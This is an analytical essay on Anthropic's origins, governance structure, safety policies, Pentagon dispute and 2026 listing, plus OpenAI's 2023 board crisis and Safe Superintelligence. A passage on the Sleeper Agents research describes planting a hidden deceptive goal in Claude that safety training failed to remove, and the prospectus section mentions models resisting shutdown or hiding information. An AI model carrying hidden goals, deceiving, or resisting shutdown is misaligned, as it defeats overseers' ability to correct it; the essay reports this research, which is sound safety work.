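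Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) describes what followed. Microsoft was about to deliver a supercomputer with 10,000 of the best chips available. Developers at the time considered a model large if it was trained on a few dozen. Amodei wanted to train a model on all 10,000 at once. Some colleagues thought that growing the models gradually would be more scientific and predictable, but OpenAI's other leaders backed him. The result was GPT-3, which had 175 billion adjustable numbers, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type.

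The founders' role is better documented than anything else about the split. Their names are on the published papers, and Anthropic presents the work as an achievement. iefimerida's *Πόσο πλούσιοι θα γίνουν οι 7 συνιδρυτές της Anthropic* notes that the prospectus credits Brown with the engineering of GPT-3, and credits Brown and Dario Amodei with a method of training models on human feedback, which later helped turn language models into chatbots.

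Amodei had safety reasons for scaling. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model good enough for people to discuss human values with it and correct its answers. He also argued that OpenAI should build the largest model it could, delay its release, and use its lead over competitors to make it safe. OpenAI instead began offering GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020. Its researchers had also published a paper, with Brown as first author, on how they built it. According to Hao, GPT-3 led DeepMind, a competitor, to put more resources into language models.

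Anthropic's founders and the colleagues they left at OpenAI both wanted to build bigger models, but the founders no longer trusted OpenAI's leaders to decide what to do with those models. This record rules out opposition to building bigger models as the reason they left, but it does not show that they were insincere about safety.

### Early funding from Jaan Tallinn and FTX

In May 2021 Anthropic raised $124 million from Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and others. Tallinn had co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2015 open letter. He and Moskovitz both funded work to reduce the risks of AI, so they were less likely than ordinary investors to press the company to release a product quickly. Moskovitz belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable money. Amodei said in 2023 that he sympathised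 with some of its ideas but did not consider himself a member.

Anthropic raised another $580 million in April 2022, of which $500 million came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. FTX had supplied about 70% of the money raised in those two rounds, but its shares carried no votes, so Bankman-Fried gained no control of Anthropic. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted him of defrauding its customers. The New Indian Express' *Five things to know about Anthropic* reports that FTX's stake sold for $884 million, which went towards repaying those customers. The mistake is awkward for a company that asked the public to trust its founders' judgement, though many investors also misjudged Bankman-Fried.

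Anthropic needed more money for what it wanted to build than philanthropists or FTX could have provided. In September 2023 it announced an investment of up to $4 billion from Amazon, and in October Google committed up to $2 billion. Within three years of leaving OpenAI, Anthropic's founders depended on large technology companies much as OpenAI depended on Microsoft.

### The argument for a safety-focused lab at the frontier

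Anthropic's founding certificate committed it to building advanced AI as well as studying it. The company's stated public benefit was to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for the improvement of humanity (quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic explained much of its reasoning for this choice in *Core Views on AI Safety* in March 2023, and its founders have explained the rest in interviews.

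Anthropic's founders believed that powerful AI was coming whether or not they built it. If models' error fell predictably with more computing power, any company with enough money could build better models, and doing so would become more profitable as the models improved.

Hao's reporting seriously challenges this belief. Google invented the type of network that GPT-3 used, but its research chief, Jeff Dean, could not persuade the company to pool its computing power for one giant language model until ChatGPT alarmed its leaders. Hao concludes that nobody else, even in Silicon Valley, spent on OpenAI's scale before ChatGPT. If she is right, the founders helped bring about what they had described as inevitable.

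The founders can answer that GPT-3 already existed by January 2021 and that they could not withdraw what they had published. That is a good defence of starting Anthropic, but not of the earlier decision to scale so fast. Timing also matters, because even if powerful AI was certain to arrive eventually, a five-year delay would have given researchers and governments more time to prepare.

The founders also argued that safety research needs the most capable models. *Core Views on AI Safety* argues that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems close to human ability, and that researchers can hardly solve problems they cannot observe. Vox describes an example from 2023, when Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger was planning a version of Claude, the company's language model, with a hidden goal of saying "paperclip" as often as possible. His team wanted to know whether ordinary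 training on human feedback would remove the deception. Kaplan warned him not to assume the answer, since training might remove a crude deception just because it was inefficient. Hubinger and his colleagues later published related experiments in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Standard safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviours they had planted, which were most persistent in the largest models.

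Those results are good evidence that model size matters for safety research, but they don't show that the researchers' employer must compete at the frontier. Outside researchers could do similar work if labs gave them enough access to their models, and they could learn a lot from models a year or two old. The founders reply that a rival might refuse access and that older models may not have the problems that future ones will. This argument is persuasive for dangers that appear suddenly as models grow, but less so for problems that smaller models already have. Always studying the newest model is also expensive, because the lab has to keep paying to build new ones.

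Third, the founders argued that a careful lab could change how other labs behaved. Financial Express' *How seven OpenAI defectors built Anthropic into a trillion-dollar AI contender* (2026) quotes Amodei telling *TIME* that he hoped Anthropic's existence "causes other organizations to become more like us". If customers and employees prefer the careful lab, its rivals have to copy its precautions to compete. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar rules after Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, which gives the argument some support.

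A lab that sells itself on safety gives its rivals a reason not to agree with it. Anthropic's internal brand strategy is to be the "healthy alternative", and Amodei has compared OpenAI to a tobacco company. Mint's *How the OpenAI-Anthropic feud could warp the future of AI* warns that the feud breeds distrust and threatens agreement on safety practices. According to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), some of Amodei's critics think he wants to slow AI down and shut out competitors. Rivals who believe this will see a proposed safety rule as an attack on their business. They are more likely to copy precautions that are cheap or that customers ask for than ones that would delay a product.

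### Whether Anthropic sped up the race

The most damaging objection is that Anthropic, as a new competitor, sped up the race. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) opens by saying that the generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies.

Defenders of the founders can reply that staying would have sped up OpenAI instead, since the group included much of the team behind GPT-3. They can also say that one more company made little difference when Google and OpenAI were already competing. The second argument was plausible in 2021, when Anthropic had raised $124 million, but not in May 2026, when investors valued it at $965 billion, more than OpenAI.

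The reply also conflicts with the hope of changing other labs, because a company too small to affect the pace of the race is probably too small to affect how its rivals behave. The founders therefore need to claim that Anthropic improves safety at other labs by enough to outweigh the time lost by speeding up the race. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to compare them.

Success has not made it easier for Anthropic to slow down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow its work unless the industry slows down together, and that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails to use AI to improve AI. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to society", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

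### The delayed release of Claude

Anthropic once gave up a chance to move first. It finished training the first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, saying it wanted to do more safety testing and avoid starting a dangerous race. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, and it became one of the fastest-growing consumer products in history. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, at first only to users it approved, and opened Claude 2 to the general public that July.

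The delay is some evidence that the founders meant what they said, since a company interested only in money would have been tempted to release a working chatbot first. But the delay seemed a smaller sacrifice at the time than it does now, because few people, even at OpenAI, expected ChatGPT to be so popular. Anthropic had also just raised $580 million and didn't urgently need customers.

Holding Claude back did little to slow the race. If releasing it in the summer would have set off the boom, waiting postponed the boom by a few months. The founders could take ChatGPT's release in the meantime as proof that powerful AI was coming anyway, but it was hardly an independent test of what would have happened without them. ChatGPT ran on a successor to GPT-3, and OpenAI had trained it with the human feedback method that Brown and Amodei had helped to invent.

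Anthropic's restraint in holding Claude back also did not spread to its rivals, who could not easily follow an example they knew little about. Anthropic said in *Core Views on AI Safety* that it began deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. By that reasoning, a lab should hold back a model that is well ahead of what the public can use, but may release it once a competitor catches up. The rule restrains only the leading lab, and any rival that doesn't share it can end the restraint by releasing a comparable model.

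## How Anthropic's promises and legal structure changed, 2021–2026

Anthropic held Claude back in 2022 on its founders' judgement alone. Over the next few years, the founders wrote limits on the company into its legal structure and then into a published safety policy, which they have since loosened. The legal structure now protects the founders well against outside shareholders, but it is less clear how well it would protect the public if the founders made a mistake.

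### The public benefit corporation and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has been a Delaware public benefit corporation since its founding, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against its public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". Delaware courts leave the balance largely to the directors, which makes the choice of directors very important.

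The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created in 2023, owns a single share in the company, called Class T. The share gives the trust no right to profits but lets it elect and remove the directors who fill a majority of the board's authorised seats. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic and knowledge of AI safety, national security, public policy or social enterprise. Anthropic chose the first trustees. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who comes from global health, now chairs the trust.

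The trustees cannot dismiss Anthropic's chief executive or order the company to withhold a model. A spokesperson confirmed that they cannot dismiss the chief executive in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, published in December 2023, when the trust elected one of five directors. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the 2026 prospectus either. But a board can dismiss a chief executive, so trustees who lost confidence in Dario Amodei could elect directors willing to remove him.

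OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, a possibility Anthropic's lawyers had already considered. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told worried investors and clients that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. Anthropic's directors have to take shareholders into account, whereas OpenAI's had no duty to make money for shareholders. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that it could happen at Anthropic too. She seems to be right that the directors have the power to remove a chief executive, although their duty to consider shareholders would probably make them slower to use it.

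The trust's majority also depends on filling its seats. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board as of October 7, 2026. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had four of the seven seats but had filled only three, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan. If the trust's three directors disagreed with the other three, the chief executive could break the tie.

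### The five classes of shares

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission on June 1, 2026, and published the prospectus on October 26. It describes five classes of stock, one of which the public can buy.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors, founders and other shareholders | One per share | Yes |
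| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| F | Founder LLC, the founders' company (one share) | 50.1% of the vote on general matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |

The seven founders own about 10% of Anthropic, but their Class F share gives them 50.1% of the vote on anything that goes to shareholders generally, including the election of directors the trust does not choose. This 50.1% stays the same however many shares Anthropic issues. Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can normally decide. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that if the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A shareholders.

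The founders cannot sell this power or leave it to their heirs. If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, the company takes back the share without paying for it after another 450 days. The trust keeps its right to elect most of the board. KSL reports that the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would make it harder for a hostile buyer to replace them all at once.

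The founders describe themselves in the prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". That is a lot to ask investors to accept, but giving control to seven people is safer than giving it to one, and four founders can outvote Dario Amodei and his sister together. The Class F share also stops a large fund from demanding faster releases, though the founders can still demand them.

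The structure limits the formal power of Anthropic's large strategic partners, because they mostly hold Class N shares, which carry no general votes. But partners that supply Anthropic with both chips and customers can still apply pressure. 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* reports that 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came through Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms.

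Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of its board. This exempts Anthropic from some of the exchange's rules, including the requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. According to KSL, Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee that nominates directors.

### A safety dispute, worked through

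In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) asks who at the company can say no when safety and profit conflict. Suppose tests suggest that a new Claude model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and that its safeguards fail too often. Suppose also that a competitor is about to release a similar model, and that Dario Amodei wants to release Claude now but the trustees want him to wait three months.

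The trustees can only advise Amodei, so the dispute goes to the board. If the trust has filled all four of its seats and its directors agree with the trustees, they outvote the other three and delay the model. If some side with Amodei, the trustees can remove them and elect directors who favour a delay. The new directors would still have to weigh shareholders' interests for themselves, but a Delaware court would probably accept an informed decision to put safety first. If Amodei ignored the board, it could dismiss him.

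The founders could not use their Class F share to vote out the trust's directors, because neither that share nor the Class A shares count in those elections. Public shareholders would have even less chance of winning a vote. They could sue, and the listing has made this much easier, because they now need to hold only $2 million of stock rather than 2% of the company. At the closing price on Anthropic's first day of trading, $2 million was about 20,600 shares, while 2% of the company was worth about $26 billion. An investor worried about safety could sue over a hasty release on the same terms.

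So the trustees would win this dispute if their directors held all four seats. With one seat empty, the vote would be three to three, and under the rules in force in early October Amodei could break the tie in his own favour. The trustees could avoid this by filling the seat before the model was released.

Nothing in the structure makes the trustees more cautious than the founders. If Amodei wanted to delay the model and the trust's directors thought he was giving up too much revenue, the same four votes could overrule him.

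### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic said in 2023 that sufficiently large majorities of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It did not publish the trust agreement or say how large those majorities had to be, so outsiders could see that the trust had a real power but not how easily shareholders could take it away. The agreement also lets the company, and groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, enforce its terms.

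loops found no provision in the certificate of incorporation in force before the company's listing that let shareholders override the trust. The certificate allowed the Class T share to become ordinary stock, but only if the trust and large majorities of several share classes agreed. He concluded that any way around the trustees must be in the unpublished agreement.

According to thezvi, the October prospectus allows the founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together, but neither the founders alone nor the public shareholders alone can do so. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had described a month earlier as a planned tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

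In the example, founders who lost on the board would need to win over the staff, which gives employees an unusual amount of voice in Hirschman's sense. Many of them joined Anthropic because they cared about safety, so they might well back the trustees. But employees also own stock, and the listing was expected to make thousands of people millionaires on paper. A delay that lowered the share price would cost them money, and a founder they had worked with for years would be asking for their support. OpenAI's staff were in a similar position in 2023, when most of them demanded Altman's return.

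The trust therefore protects well against outside investors but less well against insiders who agree with one another. That design would make sense if the main danger were investors who wanted Anthropic to cut corners. It is less reassuring if the founders and staff are wrong about a model they have built, since people who have spent a year on a project are often slow to see its flaws.

The trust will matter more as founders leave. thezvi thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety, and its choice of directors fits that view. Liddell and Narasimhan make up the board's safety and risk committee, and neither is an AI researcher. Experienced executives may be better than researchers at standing up to a chief executive, but they will have to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them when a model is dangerous.

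### The Responsible Scaling Policy

The trust decides who sits on the board, but it doesn't define what counts as too dangerous. Anthropic tried to define that in advance in its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the levels that laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic would test its models regularly as they grew more capable. If a model became able to seriously help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to strengthen its security and safeguards before going further.

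The most important part of the policy was Anthropic's promise to pause training if its models became more capable faster than it could meet these requirements. People find it easier to agree on a limit before they know what they will have to give up, and a limit agreed in advance could have helped a cautious employee argue against a profitable release. But Anthropic wrote the tests, ran them and judged the results. Its board could also change the policy without the trust's consent, as long as it consulted the trust first.

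The policy did change Anthropic's behavior. In May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third safety level because it could not rule out that the model would help people make such weapons. It added filters to block dangerous answers and tightened the protection of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. But about a week earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the third level's security standard so that it no longer covered some employees who might steal the weights. Critics complained that the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. The policy never led to a publicly announced pause in training.

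Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic would now hold back for safety only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. It promised instead to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models. It also separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

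Anthropic gave several reasons. It often could not tell clearly from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had done less about AI than it had hoped in 2023. Some protections it had planned for later models, such as security against the best-funded state hackers, were probably more than any one company could achieve alone. Above all, it argued that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace. Kaplan said in an interview that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

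Critics thought Anthropic was dropping its best-known promise just as keeping it was about to become expensive. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found the change understandable but thought it showed that methods for measuring and reducing risk were falling behind the models. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without triggering a warning.

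The tests' uncertainty justifies redesigning the thresholds but not dropping the pause, since a developer who can't tell whether a model is dangerous has more cause to wait. The argument about competitors is stronger. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals did not, it could lose its customers and many of its researchers, and the world might get the same models from someone else a few months later. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and the promise was valuable because it applied even if they kept going. If the promise was worth making then, Anthropic needed to explain what it had since learned about a danger it had already foreseen.

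Anthropic can fairly argue that an honest, limited promise is better than a grand one it would break under pressure, and outsiders can check its risk reports. The new rule is also close to the one Anthropic followed with the first Claude. But because several labs are often only months apart, the rule will seldom require anyone to stop.

### The Pentagon dispute

In 2026, the Pentagon was using Claude on classified networks under a 2025 agreement worth up to $200 million. Separately from the new policy, Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that the company allow every lawful use. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, two days after the new policy took effect.

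Amodei did not object to military work in general. He accepted that the country might one day need fully autonomous weapons, but said current models were too unreliable to control them. On surveillance, he argued that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. The Pentagon replied that it had no plans for either use and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military could carry out. That reply has some merit, since voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's founders. But it is a better argument for Congress to set the limits than for a company to sell a product for uses it considers unsafe.

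The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label designed for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. Askhoma's *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever* notes that Hegseth acted under two supply-chain laws. The label threatened Anthropic's business with military contractors as well as its government work, and the company's executives told a court that it could lose billions of dollars in revenue in 2026.

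Anthropic sued in March, and Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures that month. Allmind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that the Northern District of California ruled on August 27, without a trial, that the designation was unlawful retaliation. The ruling was a clear win for Anthropic but did not necessarily end the dispute, because the company had to challenge the designation under the second law separately, in a Washington appeals court that had refused in April to suspend it. Vedomosti's *Anthropic идет на биржу* (2026) reports that the October prospectus still listed the conflict among the risks.

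The refusal is the best evidence in this period that Anthropic's leaders will give up money for a principle. They knew they could lose the contract, and a company that cared only about money would probably have accepted the Pentagon's wording and relied on its assurances. The refusal also earned Anthropic goodwill among customers and researchers. Amodei could not have been sure in February that the financial cost would be bearable, but it was. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

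Anthropic lost a customer by standing firm against the Pentagon, which shows that its founders will give up revenue to keep some limits. The dispute is weaker evidence that they would pause training and give up their place at the frontier, because Anthropic's whole strategy depends on keeping up in the race.

### The November 2026 listing and the prospectus

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, in the largest stock market debut in history. The company sold 956 million shares at $83 each, and the founders sold more than 23 million of their own for about $1.9 billion. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total at more than $107 billion, including shares sold privately to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The shares closed at $97.17, which valued Anthropic at about $1.3 trillion, or $1.8 trillion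 including shares that employees and others have a right to receive, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for the stock because of the company's duty to humanity. Any such discount was too small to keep the price from going above the planned range of $70 to $78. Investors may have admired the mission or concluded that it would rarely cost them money.

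The prospectus gives both views some support. Anthropic warns that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities to serve its public purpose. It also describes its own product to prospective investors in terms few companies have used. Besides its warning about existential risk, it says that AI could lead to new biological weapons and could develop beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control". 24 Chasa adds that models might, in some conditions, resist being shut down or hide information.

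thezvi complains that Anthropic's prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of making models do what people intend as fairly ordinary, and plays down what the company would sacrifice for safety. This is partly because a company can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, which gives its lawyers reason to list every danger and to avoid promising a sacrifice it might not make. The warnings are therefore weak evidence of sincerity, but the absence of a firm promise is more revealing.

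Experts interviewed in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think the structure leaves Anthropic wide room to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test would come when pursuing the public benefit became costly. She wondered whether American labs would relax their models' safeguards if Chinese competitors offered models that answered anything. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said that if Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, its directors might have been free to refuse Elon Musk's high offer.

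Anthropic lists drifting from its mission as a risk. Newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές* reports that the causes Anthropic names include competition, rapid growth and the departure of senior staff. The company has also pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, which could do a lot of good but would not make any model safer to release.

In its prospectus, Anthropic refuses to slow down alone, which is consistent with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company will still accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors with standing access to its models and practices, whatever its rivals do.

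Anthropic's contracts would make it even harder to slow down alone. The company has committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next ten years. 24 Chasa reports that Anthropic either can't cancel about 80% of this or must pay it whether or not it uses the capacity. That 80% averages more than $40 billion a year. By November 2, the company's total contractual obligations had reached $895.4 billion, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. If Anthropic paused training, it could use some of the chips to serve customers or study safety, but it would have to keep paying for them with revenue from older models while its competitors sold newer ones.

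## The 2023 OpenAI board crisis, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab

OpenAI's directors tried to replace their chief executive in November 2023, but he was back within five days. On paper, they were in a stronger position than Anthropic's trustees, who have never had to test whether they could replace Anthropic's chief executive. As directors of a nonprofit, OpenAI's board members had no duty to make money for investors, and the bylaws let a majority of them remove any director without warning.

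Three directors had left earlier that year and had not been replaced, so the board had six members. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, sided with the three who did not work at OpenAI: Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of CSET. On November 17 the four dismissed Sam Altman with five to ten minutes' notice and removed Greg Brockman as chairman. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with them but gave no examples.

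### How staff, investors and Microsoft brought Altman back

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him. Investors had been about to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computing power, had received almost no warning. It pressed for Altman's return, as did the investment firm Thrive Capital.

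The board instead hired Emmett Shear, who had run the video site Twitch. Microsoft then offered Altman and Brockman their own new research team and said it would have jobs for colleagues who followed. Of OpenAI's 770 employees, 745 signed a letter on November 20 threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Murati signed it, as did Sutskever, who publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal.

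Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made their threat to resign believable. They could have moved together to a company that had the chips and a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so they would not have lost their colleagues and computing resources as people who resign individually do. The directors would still have had the nonprofit, but without nearly all the people its work depended on.

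Some directors seem to have considered OpenAI's collapse acceptable. Sutskever later testified that Toner had said letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with its mission. This is a defensible reading of a Charter that puts humanity first. But if the staff had carried on the same work at Microsoft, the collapse would have slowed the research only briefly and moved it to a company with no nonprofit overseeing it.

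The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of both labs. Dario Amodei declined. The proposal only loosely resembled the Charter's promise to assist a careful rival, because the directors were looking for someone to run OpenAI and nobody claimed that Anthropic was close to AGI.

Altman returned on November 22. Of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo kept his seat. The former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined the board. Altman stayed off it at first and agreed to an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. In March 2024 the firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal", and he rejoined the board. OpenAI published a summary, but *The New Yorker* reported in 2026 that the firm never produced a written report.

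The nonprofit board had the legal power to overrule the company but could not use it against the combined opposition of the staff, the investors and the main supplier. The board asked hundreds of people to accept a decision that threatened their savings, and for days it refused to tell them why. Sutskever later said that the process had been rushed and the directors inexperienced. Another board with its evidence ready to show might have kept enough of the staff to hold out.

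### Complaints about candour and complaints about safety

Most of what the public knows about the board's reasons came out later. In May 2024 Toner said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She said he had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She also said two executives had reported "psychological abuse" and supplied screenshots.

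In October 2025, Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. He said he had wanted Altman gone for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer friendly with Altman. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he had not checked some of the stories with the people in them.

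Murati's recorded testimony, played at the trial in 2026, supported part of the memo. She said Altman had falsely told her that the legal department had exempted a new model from review by OpenAI's deployment safety board. Keach Hagey had already reported a similar episode involving GPT-4 Turbo, in which the company's top lawyer was confused about where Altman had got that impression. Murati also said that Altman told different people opposite things, but she worked for his return because she feared the company would collapse. By the time the directors most needed to explain themselves, they had lost both of their main witnesses.

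WilmerHale attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concern about product safety or the pace of development. Shear also denied that the directors had removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* describes the quarrel as ideological, saying that Sutskever wanted to limit the models to protect the public and Altman wanted profit and speed. There was a quarrel of that kind at OpenAI, but the board did not give it as the reason for the dismissal.

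The testimony fits a complaint mainly about candour, with safety as one of the subjects on which Altman had allegedly misled people. He denies deceiving the board. Complaints about candour and safety are hard to separate in practice, because part-time directors with no testing staff of their own know only what the chief executive and his deputies tell them about a dangerous model.

### The superalignment team and its 20%

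Four months before the crisis, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out, within four years, how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. The team planned to build an AI system about as good as a human safety researcher, check it thoroughly, and have many copies of it do the rest of the research.

In December 2023 the team published an experiment on whether a weak supervisor can train a stronger model. The researchers used a small model as a stand-in for people, who will eventually have to supervise systems that understand more than they do. They trained GPT-4 on answers from a model at the level of GPT-2, many of them wrong. With a training method that encouraged it to trust its own confident answers, GPT-4 performed at about the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks rather than simply copying the mistakes. The result was encouraging,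 but the method recovered only part of GPT-4's ability and worked much less well on other tasks.

OpenAI had promised the team 20% of "the compute we've secured to date". If that meant a fifth of what OpenAI held in July 2023, spread over four years, the team's share of the total would shrink as the company bought more chips. Even so, *Fortune*'s Jeremy Kahn reported in May 2024 that the team never received the promised amount and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests. Four people who had worked on or with the team told *The New Yorker* that it got 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power. Keeping the promise would have been a costly signal, but outsiders could not measure whether OpenAI kept it.

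Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Sutskever left politely, but Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and struggling for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". At the time, departing staff who criticised OpenAI still risked losing their shares under its exit agreements. Altman replied to Leike, agreeing that OpenAI had a lot more to do.

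Leike joined Anthropic later that month to continue much the same research. His departure is the clearest case in this period of someone leaving over safety, because his complaint concerned resources he had been promised and didn't depend on anyone's opinion of Altman's character.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, took over much of its alignment work and then left for Anthropic in August 2024. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on research, and he denied that OpenAI had failed to support such work. Six months later he left Anthropic and became chief scientist of Murati's new company. His moves are poor evidence for either side of the argument about OpenAI, but they show how easily people with his experience can change employers.

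### Safe Superintelligence's original plan

On June 19, 2024, Sutskever announced Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, whom Fortune (2024) describes as a former AI executive at Apple. The company's founding statement, *Superintelligence is within reach*, promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". SSI would sell nothing until it had built one, so product cycles would not distract it, and its business model would protect both safety and progress from short-term commercial pressure.

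Anthropic's founders had accepted customers and relied on the company's legal structure to limit investors' influence, but Sutskever tried to do without customers. A lab with no product can't rush one out in response to a competitor's release, and it doesn't have to divide its chips between research and users, a division Leike had complained about.

But the statement also says SSI will advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead of them. It doesn't explain how to measure whether safety is ahead, or what SSI would do if it fell behind. It mentions no trust, outside director or other body that could overrule the founders. SSI's protection from commercial pressure depends on the patience of its investors, who the company says share its aims.

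Safe Superintelligence (SSI) raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a valuation of $5 billion, and about $2 billion more in spring 2025 at $30 billion, when it had around 20 employees. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer's Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, relaying *The Wall Street Journal*, reports that the company discouraged employees from naming it on LinkedIn and that job candidates had to put their phones in a signal-blocking box. Sutskever told associates he had found a "different mountain to climb" from the one OpenAI was on.

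### How Sutskever revised the plan

Meta tried to buy Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in 2025, and Sutskever refused. Gross, who had been chief executive, left on June 29 and joined Meta. In SSI's *Updates* (2025), Sutskever told staff and investors that he was taking over as chief executive and that they had the computing power and the team they needed. His refusal is fairly good evidence that he cared about the company's independence, since a sale would have made him very rich without his having to build anything.

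By November 2025, Ilya Sutskever was less sure that SSI should go straight to superintelligence. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked whether that was still the plan, he said "Maybe." He still saw merit in avoiding what he called the rat race. But he thought superintelligence might take a long time, and he had come to think it valuable for people to see powerful AI at work. He argued that even those who build AI find it hard to imagine systems much stronger than today's, and that seeing such systems persuades people far more than reading an essay about them.

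Patel also objected that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them. He could not think of a technology that engineers had made safe mainly by thinking about it in advance. Sutskever replied that SSI would release even a superintelligence gradually. He pictured it as something like a very gifted 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns each job by doing it. He also said he now gave more weight to releasing AI early and in steps, and that this might change the company's plans.

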